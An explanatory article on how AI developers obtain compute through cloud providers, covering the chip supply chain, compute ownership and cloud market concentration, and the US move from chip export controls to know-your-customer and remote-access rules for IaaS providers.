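# Cloud providers and the AI compute supply chain: why US AI policy came to focus on Infrastructure as a Service

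## How computing power reaches an AI developer

Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) is the renting of computing hardware over a network. A cloud provider runs servers in large buildings called data centres, and customers rent the processors, storage and network connections there and choose what software to run on them. Companies that develop advanced AI get much of their computing power (usually shortened to "compute") this way, from a fairly small number of providers. Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to take advantage of this reliance. It has proposed that providers check who their foreign customers are and report very large AI projects, and in November 2026 it moved to stop companies from China and some other countries from renting chips that they cannot buy without a US licence.

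### Renting hardware, a platform or finished software

The usual American definition of these services comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes cloud computing as network access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can take up and give back quickly, with little work by the provider. It sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls.

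In Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the customer gets processing, storage and networks and can "deploy and run arbitrary software" on them. The provider controls the machines and the software that divides them among customers, while the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, and sometimes a few network components such as firewalls. In Platform as a Service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system and supplies programming languages and tools. The customer controls the application it brings and perhaps some settings of the environment the application runs in. In Software as a Service (SaaS), the provider supplies a finished application, such as web-based email, and the customer controls at most a few user settings.

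A developer that rents a thousand chips and trains its own model on them is using IaaS. A firm that feeds its data into a provider's ready-made training tool is using something closer to PaaS, and a person typing questions into a chatbot is using SaaS. PaaS is the difficult category for a regulator because some platforms give the customer nearly as much freedom as bare hardware would. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues for regulating AI through cloud providers, therefore classifies services by whether the customer has enough freedom to decide what the hardware does, rather than by these labels. That test includes some PaaS and excludes access to AI models that the provider has already set up.

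NIST's definition is also dated. It describes customers who obtain server time without dealing with anyone at the provider, and who share a pool of machines with many others. The largest AI developers instead negotiate contracts worth billions of dollars for years of capacity. The definition is still accurate in saying that cloud systems meter what each customer uses, typically to bill for it.

### One chip, from design to rental

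Most AI work runs on specialised processors. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used to draw images in video games and suit AI because they do many calculations at once. A GPU from NVIDIA, the leading designer, passes through several companies before an AI developer can use it.

NVIDIA designs the chip and writes much of the software that makes it useful, but it contracts out the manufacturing. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), outside suppliers take part in every phase of manufacturing. Foundries, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, make the wafers, which are discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. Packaging then mounts the processor and memory close together on one base so data can pass between them quickly. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron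 and Fabrinet assemble and test the final product. The contractors work to NVIDIA's order, and NVIDIA sells the finished product.

The manufacturing steps themselves matter to export control because a foundry makes the design that a customer sends it, and the customer may be hiding who it is or what the chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces US export controls, therefore set out checks for foundries and for packaging and testing companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

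Server makers then build the chips into working computers with ordinary processors, cooling and network links. The systems sold have grown large. NVIDIA's Blackwell design, for example, joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled system. Some of NVIDIA's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the first outside owner of a chip is often a company that will never run an AI model on it. As a result, the chip's designer may not be able to tell from its own sales records where the chip ends up.

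The servers then go into a data centre, whose operator provides land, power, cooling and network connections. The operator may own the servers, or it may own only the building and house a tenant's servers. Pilz and Heim (2023) noted in *Compute at Scale*, a study of the data centre industry, that a data centre's customer may use the compute itself or rent it out as a cloud service. The cloud provider adds metering, security, support and the software that divides the servers among customers. It may own or lease the chips, and it may or may not own the building. The AI developer, at the end of the chain, can use the chips remotely for as long as it pays.

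Amazon and Google design their own AI chips (Trainium and TPUs, respectively) and rent them out through their own clouds, so one company can be the chip's designer, owner and cloud provider.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a small number of companies dominate several of the early steps in the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Those steps were the natural place for export controls to begin. But one company can own a chip, a second can house it and a third can use it, each in a different country. A rule about shipping chips is easier to apply to the first two than to the third, because only data crosses a border when a customer logs in.

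### Why a training run needs thousands of chips

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training a large model is a single job that occupies many chips for weeks or months, while inference is a continuous stream of small jobs that a developer can spread over many sites, because one user's question seldom depends on another's. The two also look different from outside. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield explained in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that chips that serve users need constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

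The size of a training run can be measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second is a measure of speed. The October 2023 presidential order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any developer had used for a model at the time.

Rough arithmetic shows why nobody trains a model this large on a handful of chips. A single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or some 3,200 years, to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days if they ran at peak speed without pausing. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 per cent of their peak speed,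 the developer needs 25,000 of them to finish in the same time.

Those chips also have to work as one machine. In a common arrangement, each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change, and then all the chips combine their results before the next round begins. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. A slow connection anywhere leaves expensive chips idle, so the network between them matters nearly as much as the chips. NVIDIA now sells equipment meant to join hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what is effectively a single computer.

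In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs needed chips in the same physical place. Their claim probably describes a strong tendency of the technology at the time. The November 2026 rule already accounts for runs that span several sites. It adds together the chips in data centres that are networked to operate as a whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A frontier developer still needs a very large block of well-connected chips, all available at once, and few companies can supply one.

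### Measuring a chip before anyone uses it

FLOP measures the size of a job, but an export official has to judge a chip before it has done any job. For this, US rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. For example, a chip might peak at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 16,000 in both cases. Without the adjustment, the same chip could look twice as powerful depending on which bit length its data sheet used. Adding up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre gives its aggregate TPP, the quantity used in the November 2026 rule.

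TPP does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, and both limit real performance. US rules therefore also cover other properties. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its bandwidth for links to other chips. As a result, NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that exceeded the remaining demand.

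Thresholds in FLOP and TPP can also cover different customers, because FLOP measures the work done and TPP measures the capacity to do it. A thousand of the chips in the example above, running at full capacity for a little over three years, would perform the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations as ten thousand of them in 116 days. A FLOP threshold would treat those two customers alike, but a TPP threshold could cover only the one with ten thousand chips.

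### Why developers rent, build or do both

AI developers who rent computing power do so mainly for financial reasons. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips costs billions of dollars before it produces anything. Heim and colleagues attributed developers' frequent use of cloud providers to this upfront cost and to the economies of scale that large operators enjoy. Companies as large as Google or Meta can build their own clusters, but most developers cannot, or at least could not when they started.

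Renting also has drawbacks, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, but they also sell competing AI products. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that they might put their own need for chips first, or learn from its usage how its business works. Between May and October 2026 Anthropic also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the NVIDIA GPUs involved. To avoid depending on any one supplier, Anthropic has written software that moves work between clouds and between four families of chip.

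Anthropic has now begun to arrange its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct. Under the plan, partner companies find the sites, power and buildings and run the facilities, and Anthropic leases the compute from them for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion before interest. A developer that is "building" data centres may therefore own very little of what it uses. Anthropic was already relying on leases before this programme. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a trade newsletter's reading of the prospectus, reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by 30 June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had yet to begin.

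It is unclear whether such a lease counts as IaaS. NIST's definition allows for a "private cloud" that serves one organisation and belongs to another, but a five-year lease of dedicated machines hardly resembles the self-service pool that the same definition describes. Companies that build for their own use raise a related problem, because they have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues wanted oversight to cover these companies too, so that a large firm could not escape it by saying it was not a customer. A rule aimed at cloud providers has to settle such cases, which involve some of the world's largest users of compute.

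### How US policy moved from chips to cloud providers

The idea of making cloud providers identify their customers is older than the chip controls and came from concern about hackers. It became AI policy in 2023, and the government then gradually shifted its attention from the sale of chips to their rental.

- 19 January 2021: President Trump signs an order on malicious cyber activity, which tells the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify who their foreign customers are.
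- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of computers that contain them, the controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised a year later.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden's order on AI calls for reports on the largest training runs, including those that foreign customers carry out on US clouds. President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
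- 29 January 2024: The Commerce Department proposes a rule under which IaaS providers would identify foreign customers and report their large training runs.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and will replace it.
- January 2026: A rule in the Federal Register on licensed chip sales to China makes the recipient screen its own customers, to prevent unauthorised remote access.
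- 19 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

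## Who owns and rents out AI computing power

A duty on cloud providers covers only rented compute, so its scope depends on who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. Some leading AI developers own most of the chips they use, while others own almost none.

### Chip design and manufacture

The early steps of the supply chain are the most concentrated. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) names TSMC as the dominant chip manufacturer and ASML of the Netherlands as the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

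In chip design, the size of NVIDIA's lead depends on the measure. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts NVIDIA's share of the market for AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) at more than 80 per cent. That is believable as a share of sales but not as a share of computing power. Estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, imply that Google's TPUs alone make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

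NVIDIA's chips account for most of the world's AI compute, but for a smaller share than its sales suggest. Price probably explains much of the gap. Google has so far kept its TPUs rather than selling them, so they hardly show up in sales figures. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google spent some $12–13 billion on the chips themselves in 2025, when NVIDIA's data centre revenue was around $200 billion.

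### Cloud revenue and a concentration index

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26 per cent of this, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier that year, had 3 per cent, and Anthropic, Salesforce and the AI cloud company CoreWeave had 2 per cent each. Another twelve companies had around 1 per cent each.

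Economists often summarise such a list with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal companies scores 1,000. For the cloud market, the sum is:

26<sup>2</sup> + 19<sup>2</sup> + 16<sup>2</sup> + (2 × 4<sup>2</sup>) + 3<sup>2</sup> + (3 × 2<sup>2</sup>) + (12 × 1<sup>2</sup>) = 1,358

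AWS, Microsoft and Google contribute 1,293 of those points. The companies listed cover about 90 per cent of the market, and the small firms that share the rest could add only about 10 points. Because Synergy rounds the market shares, the true total could be several dozen points higher or lower. Either way, it is well below 1,800, the level above which a market counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

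Individual cloud markets can be much more concentrated than a worldwide index for all cloud services suggests. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of the IaaS market in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Those two shares alone would contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to an index for that market.

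### Why revenue and compute give different rankings

Epoch AI counts chips instead of revenue. It measures them in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to that of NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

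The table sets the revenue shares that Haranas reported beside each owner's approximate part of Epoch AI's world total.

| Company | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Share of AI compute owned, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 26% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 17% |
| Google | 16% | 25% |
| Oracle | 4% | 5% |
| Meta | not listed | 11% |
| Chinese companies together | about 10% | 5% |

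Amazon leads in cloud revenue but owns about half as much AI compute as Google. One reason is that cloud revenue comes from everything businesses run or store in the cloud, including websites, databases and files. Most of these services need no AI chips, and Amazon has led that market for well over a decade.

Many owners also keep a large part of their AI chips for their own use. Meta, which has no cloud division, uses its chips to develop AI models and to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its services. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest goes to its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and products such as Search.

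The two measures also treat resale differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each rented chip to the cloud company that supplies it. But the same chip can generate revenue for two companies, as when Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Anthropic owns very few chips but appears in Synergy's ranking, presumably because businesses pay to use its models over the internet.

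Epoch AI estimates these figures from chip companies' revenue, analysts' reports and the owners' spending. The figures exclude chips smuggled into China and group around a fifth of the world's compute under "other" owners, without a breakdown. They count chips from the time of sale, although installation can take weeks or months more. The ranking of the largest owners is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

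The relevant measure for a duty on IaaS providers is how much AI compute one company rents to another. Cloud revenue includes ordinary computing, and chip ownership includes chips that nobody rents, so both are too broad. Looking at each leading developer separately gives a better idea.

### Where the leading developers get their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The table also shows where that compute comes from, including contracts the companies signed in 2026.

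| Developer | Compute used, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main sources by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Mostly owned by Google, which also rents from SpaceX |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX |
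| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly owned by Meta, which also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly owned by SpaceX |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI inferred from these figures and the likely mix of chips that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold in each of the two years. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can only guess how the parent companies divide their chips between AI laboratories and other uses.

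Anthropic's largest known site at the end of 2025 was an Amazon campus in Indiana, where it used Amazon's Trainium chips with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. In April 2026 it signed large new agreements with Amazon and Google and took on CoreWeave as a supplier. The first part of its deal with SpaceX followed in May. Under the deal, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

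The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, used 2.9 million. If long leases count as IaaS, a duty on IaaS providers would have covered about half of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. The true share was somewhat higher because Meta had also begun to rent, but Google, Meta and xAI owned most of the compute they used.

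The rented share can change quickly even if no chips move. While xAI trained its own models on Colossus 1, the site had no outside customer and no IaaS provider. Now that Anthropic rents it, SpaceX is a provider with a customer it could identify and report on. Purchases can lower the rented share. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs, and a duty on providers to identify and report on customers would not cover any chips that Anthropic owns and runs itself.

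Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that these five developers probably had less than half of them. Smaller developers, companies that run openly published models, and AI systems for images, biology or recommendations probably use much of the rest. Some of that compute is also rented, so the providers' reach extends well beyond the best-known companies.

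### Whether neoclouds have diluted the market

A neocloud is a newer cloud provider that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best-known example. Its quarterly cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, and it entered the top ten cloud providers at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Synergy's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* reports that a few months earlier, revenue from renting out GPUs was growing by over 200 per cent a year across the market.

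So far this growth has taken little from the three largest companies. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that their combined share of cloud revenue rose from 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 to 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was back at 61 per cent. The three companies' contribution to the concentration index fell proportionally more in that last year, from 1,410 to 1,293, but mostly because Google gained share while Amazon lost it.

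Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, became more concentrated. The five largest US owners increased their combined share by eight percentage points during 2024 and 2025, even as the neoclouds grew rapidly. One early sign of a reversal is that NVIDIA said its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the largest five, and that the largest five's share of its data centre revenue had fallen to slightly over half.

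Neoclouds also have business ties to the large companies that a list of market shares doesn't show. CoreWeave's customers include Meta and OpenAI, and Microsoft buys neocloud capacity to resell. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. For now, neoclouds have added to the number of companies that a rule on providers would have to cover, but the largest providers are about as dominant as they were three years ago.

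### Providers that invest in their customers

Some cloud companies partly own the developers that rent from them. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received substantial equity, rights to part of the developers' revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so some of the money came back to the investor as cloud revenue.

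The staff worried that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, and costly for the partner developer to change providers. They also noted that the cloud companies received sensitive technical and business information that others could not see. A provider with a duty to report on a developer may also be its investor and competitor.

The concern about changing providers looks weaker now, at least for the two developers in the report. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic can move work between several clouds. Both developers still depend heavily on companies that partly own them.

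### What competition authorities found about switching

Ordinary cloud customers switch providers much less readily. The CMA found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent do so in a year. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds, and each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer that leaves may have to rebuild software and retrain staff. Large customers more often use several clouds but still tend to spend most of their money with one.

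The CMA concluded that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. It also found that Microsoft made some of its widely used software more expensive or less convenient to run on rival clouds. It calculated that if prices were 5 per cent too high on average, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

These findings apply only loosely to AI compute. The CMA treated the rental of AI chips as a separate service because customers cannot substitute it for ordinary IaaS. It also noted that the few buyers were mainly AI developers. It thought AI had not yet changed competition between cloud providers much, but expected the effect to grow.

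The decision recommended that the CMA's board consider an investigation that could lead to special obligations for AWS and Microsoft, but the board chose to negotiate first. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) set out the two companies' offers, including no egress fees for UK customers during a switching period of at least 180 days and lower fees for those who use several clouds. The board opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software instead. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status" in that area, which would let the CMA impose rules on the company's conduct.

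The European Union went further on the cloud services themselves. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission made AWS and Microsoft Azure the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the two services' leading position over nearly two decades and the proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to leave. The Commission gave AI more weight than the CMA had a year and a half earlier, finding that heavy investment in AI services reinforces businesses' dependence on the two services.

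Neither cloud service met the law's usual numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud companies sell mainly through contracts with businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. The Commission therefore relied on its power to designate a company after a market investigation, in which it can consider factors such as size, lock-in and switching costs.

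AWS and Azure have six months to comply. They must then let users move their data out continuously and in real time, and they may not hinder users from switching between software services on their clouds. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Faisal (2026) reported in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objected to the omission of Google Cloud. In a separate investigation, the Commission is still examining how well the law suits cloud services.

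### Where the chips are

The location of compute matters to regulators because a government can most easily enforce its rules on data centres inside its own borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues made what they describe as the first attempt to map the AI chips in public clouds. They covered three American providers (AWS, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) as of October 2023. Each provider divides its cloud into "regions", groups of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers choose the region where their work runs. The researchers recorded which NVIDIA chips each region offered, using the providers' websites and customer interfaces, and interviewed ten experts.

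They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, together nearly half the total. But the US had much better chips. Nine regions offered the H100, then NVIDIA's most powerful chip for training: eight in the US and one in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions relied on the V100, a chip from 2017, although nine offered the A100 from 2020.

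The researchers divided the world into a "Compute North", whose chips suit the training of AI models, a "Compute South", whose older chips are more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Deserts", which have no public cloud AI compute. US export controls help to explain why China has older chips, but not why most other countries were also behind. The researchers suggested that new chips may reach the American market first, or that early demand there may have attracted investment, which in turn attracted more.

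The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few GPUs counted the same as one with thousands. Providers keep their chip numbers secret, but the experts generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type. If they were right, the census understates the US lead. The census also omitted TPUs, private clusters and all neoclouds, which have all grown a great deal since 2023.

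More recent figures suggest that the American lead has lasted, but they differ on China's share. MUFG, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of frontier AI compute in 2025–26, China 15 per cent and the EU less than 5 per cent. Epoch AI's data on ownership give Chinese companies only about 5 per cent. The two figures probably rest on different data. Ownership is also a poor guide to location, since American cloud companies often build abroad and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China, which Epoch AI counts as the provider's.

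## Why policymakers looked to cloud providers

The case for regulating AI through cloud providers is that compute is easier to control than anything else a developer needs, that the most capable models need a great deal of it, and that a company renting it out already knows its customers and can cut them off. Some of these claims are much better supported than others, and they do not all serve the same purpose.

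### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares the four and identifies the properties that make compute the easiest to regulate.

AI compute at large scale is detectable because it takes so much hardware, power and space. The large clusters of 2024 held tens of thousands of chips, drew dozens of megawatts and filled buildings the size of several football fields. An operator could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Even when officials know where a data centre is, they cannot tell which models are running there without the operator's help.

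Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms stop being excludable once someone publishes them. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, as the figures on chip design and manufacture show.

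Sastry and colleagues rated each input on these properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

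These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The last column helps explain why so many proposals focus on training. A finished model is a set of files that outsiders can hardly find or measure, so a government that wants some control over it has good reason to act before training ends.

All of this helps a regulator only if building the most capable models takes a lot of compute, and so far each generation has needed more than the last. A language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as its developer adds compute, data and parameters, so developers have added all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. General performance improves smoothly, but individual abilities can appear suddenly, so the size of a training run is a better guide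 to how capable a model will be overall than to whether it will have a particular dangerous skill.

### Four jobs for a provider

Policymakers looked to cloud providers because a provider already has a contract with the developer, bills it and controls its access to the machines. Heim and colleagues described four roles a provider could play.

- Securer: the provider guards its buildings and networks so that thieves cannot copy a customer's model. Heim and colleagues thought the usual defences were probably good enough against opportunists, provided that customers also protected their own systems, but not against well-resourced experts.
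- Record keeper: the provider stores details of who rented how much compute and when, so that investigators can trace a model to its developer after an accident or a crime.
- Verifier: the provider checks what a customer has told the government. A developer might say that it used its chips to train several small models, for example, when it had in fact trained one model large enough to report.
- Enforcer: the provider refuses to supply compute for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or shuts down a customer that has broken the rules.

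Cloud providers can help verify what AI developers report about themselves. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required American developers to report their large training runs but did not explain how anyone would check the reports. Heim and colleagues pointed out that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. A provider, which did not train the model, can give a second account of the same training run. Because it serves many AI companies, it can also identify the few that use enough compute to warrant scrutiny, so the regulator doesn't have to examine them all.

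However, a provider has a financial interest in granting access, because it earns money by doing so and may partly own the customer. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted the government to set the rules for who gets access, and providers only to carry them out.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

A few months earlier, Egan and Heim (2023) had worked out a procedure in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowing know-your-customer (KYC) rules from banking. These rules require a company to verify who its customers are and sometimes who owns them.

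Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the total FLOP used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of projects. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods improved. The provider would count each customer's chip-hours, which it needs for billing anyway, and convert them to FLOP. Warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give the provider time to start the checks. If a customer reached the threshold without completing them, the provider would end its access.

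The provider would ask for proof of incorporation and the names of the company's directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would check the answers against government registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would then check the customer against a list of warning signs, which might include being on the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US exports), money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the best current models need. The provider would report any matches to the Commerce Department, where a new unit would run the scheme, and keep records of both approvals and refusals.

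Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases. Frontier developers use so much more compute than everyone else that most customers would be far below the threshold or clearly above it. An order for thousands of chips also usually goes through a sales team, so the provider would know about it in advance. They were less confident about customers who split a project among several providers to stay below the threshold. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

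### Chip seller, cloud provider or developer

A government could place the main regulatory duties on the company that sells the chips or the one that develops the model, instead of on the cloud provider. These companies know different things and can act at different times.

| Point of control | What it can know | When it can act | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller | The direct buyer, the type and number of chips, and the use the buyer declares | Before shipment | Later owners, recipients of smuggled chips, and customers who rent |
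| Cloud provider | The customer, and how many chips it rents for how long | Before and during the rental | Companies that own their chips, customers of providers outside the rule, and customers who divide a job among providers |
| AI developer | The model's data, purpose and test results | At any stage, including after release | Developers that conceal their work or are beyond the reach of US law |

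The developer knows by far the most about a model, and only the developer can test it or change how it behaves. But it is also the company whose statements the government wants to check. The chip seller has a lot of influence over its customers until it ships the chips and very little afterwards, and it often does not know who the final user is.

A cloud provider knows less about a model than its developer does, but more than the chip seller about who is using the chips. The main disadvantage of relying on providers is incomplete coverage, since some of the largest developers own most of the compute they use. Heim and colleagues presented duties on providers as a supplement to rules for developers, which seems right given how much a provider cannot see.

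### Why a rental is easier to limit than a sale

Once a chip leaves the country, the exporter cannot take it back or control how the buyer uses it. Egan and Heim argued that this forces export controls to be blunt. A few advanced chips in China would not worry the US government much, but buyers can accumulate them.

A company that buys 2,000 chips a year has 10,000 after five years and can link them for one large training run. A company that rents 2,000 chips for those five years never has more than 2,000 at a time, and it has none when the contract ends. The provider can also reduce the number of chips, limit total use or make access conditional. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a developer that has to submit audit results before it can rent enough compute for a large deployment.

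Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. They thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own capacity, which the United States could neither observe nor switch off. They preferred to require a licence for large rentals to organisations on the Entity List. The November 2026 rule goes considerably further, because it covers large-scale access by companies based in China whether or not they are on that list.

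Ending a rental does not undo the work the customer has already done, though. A customer that has finished training can copy its model and leave. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett also doubts that a state could ever prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

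Whoever runs the data centre also has the power to cut off a customer. If that is a foreign company, the US government may have no direct way to order a shutdown. The November 2026 rule applies to chip shipments to such data centres, so its control over rental depends partly on control over sales.

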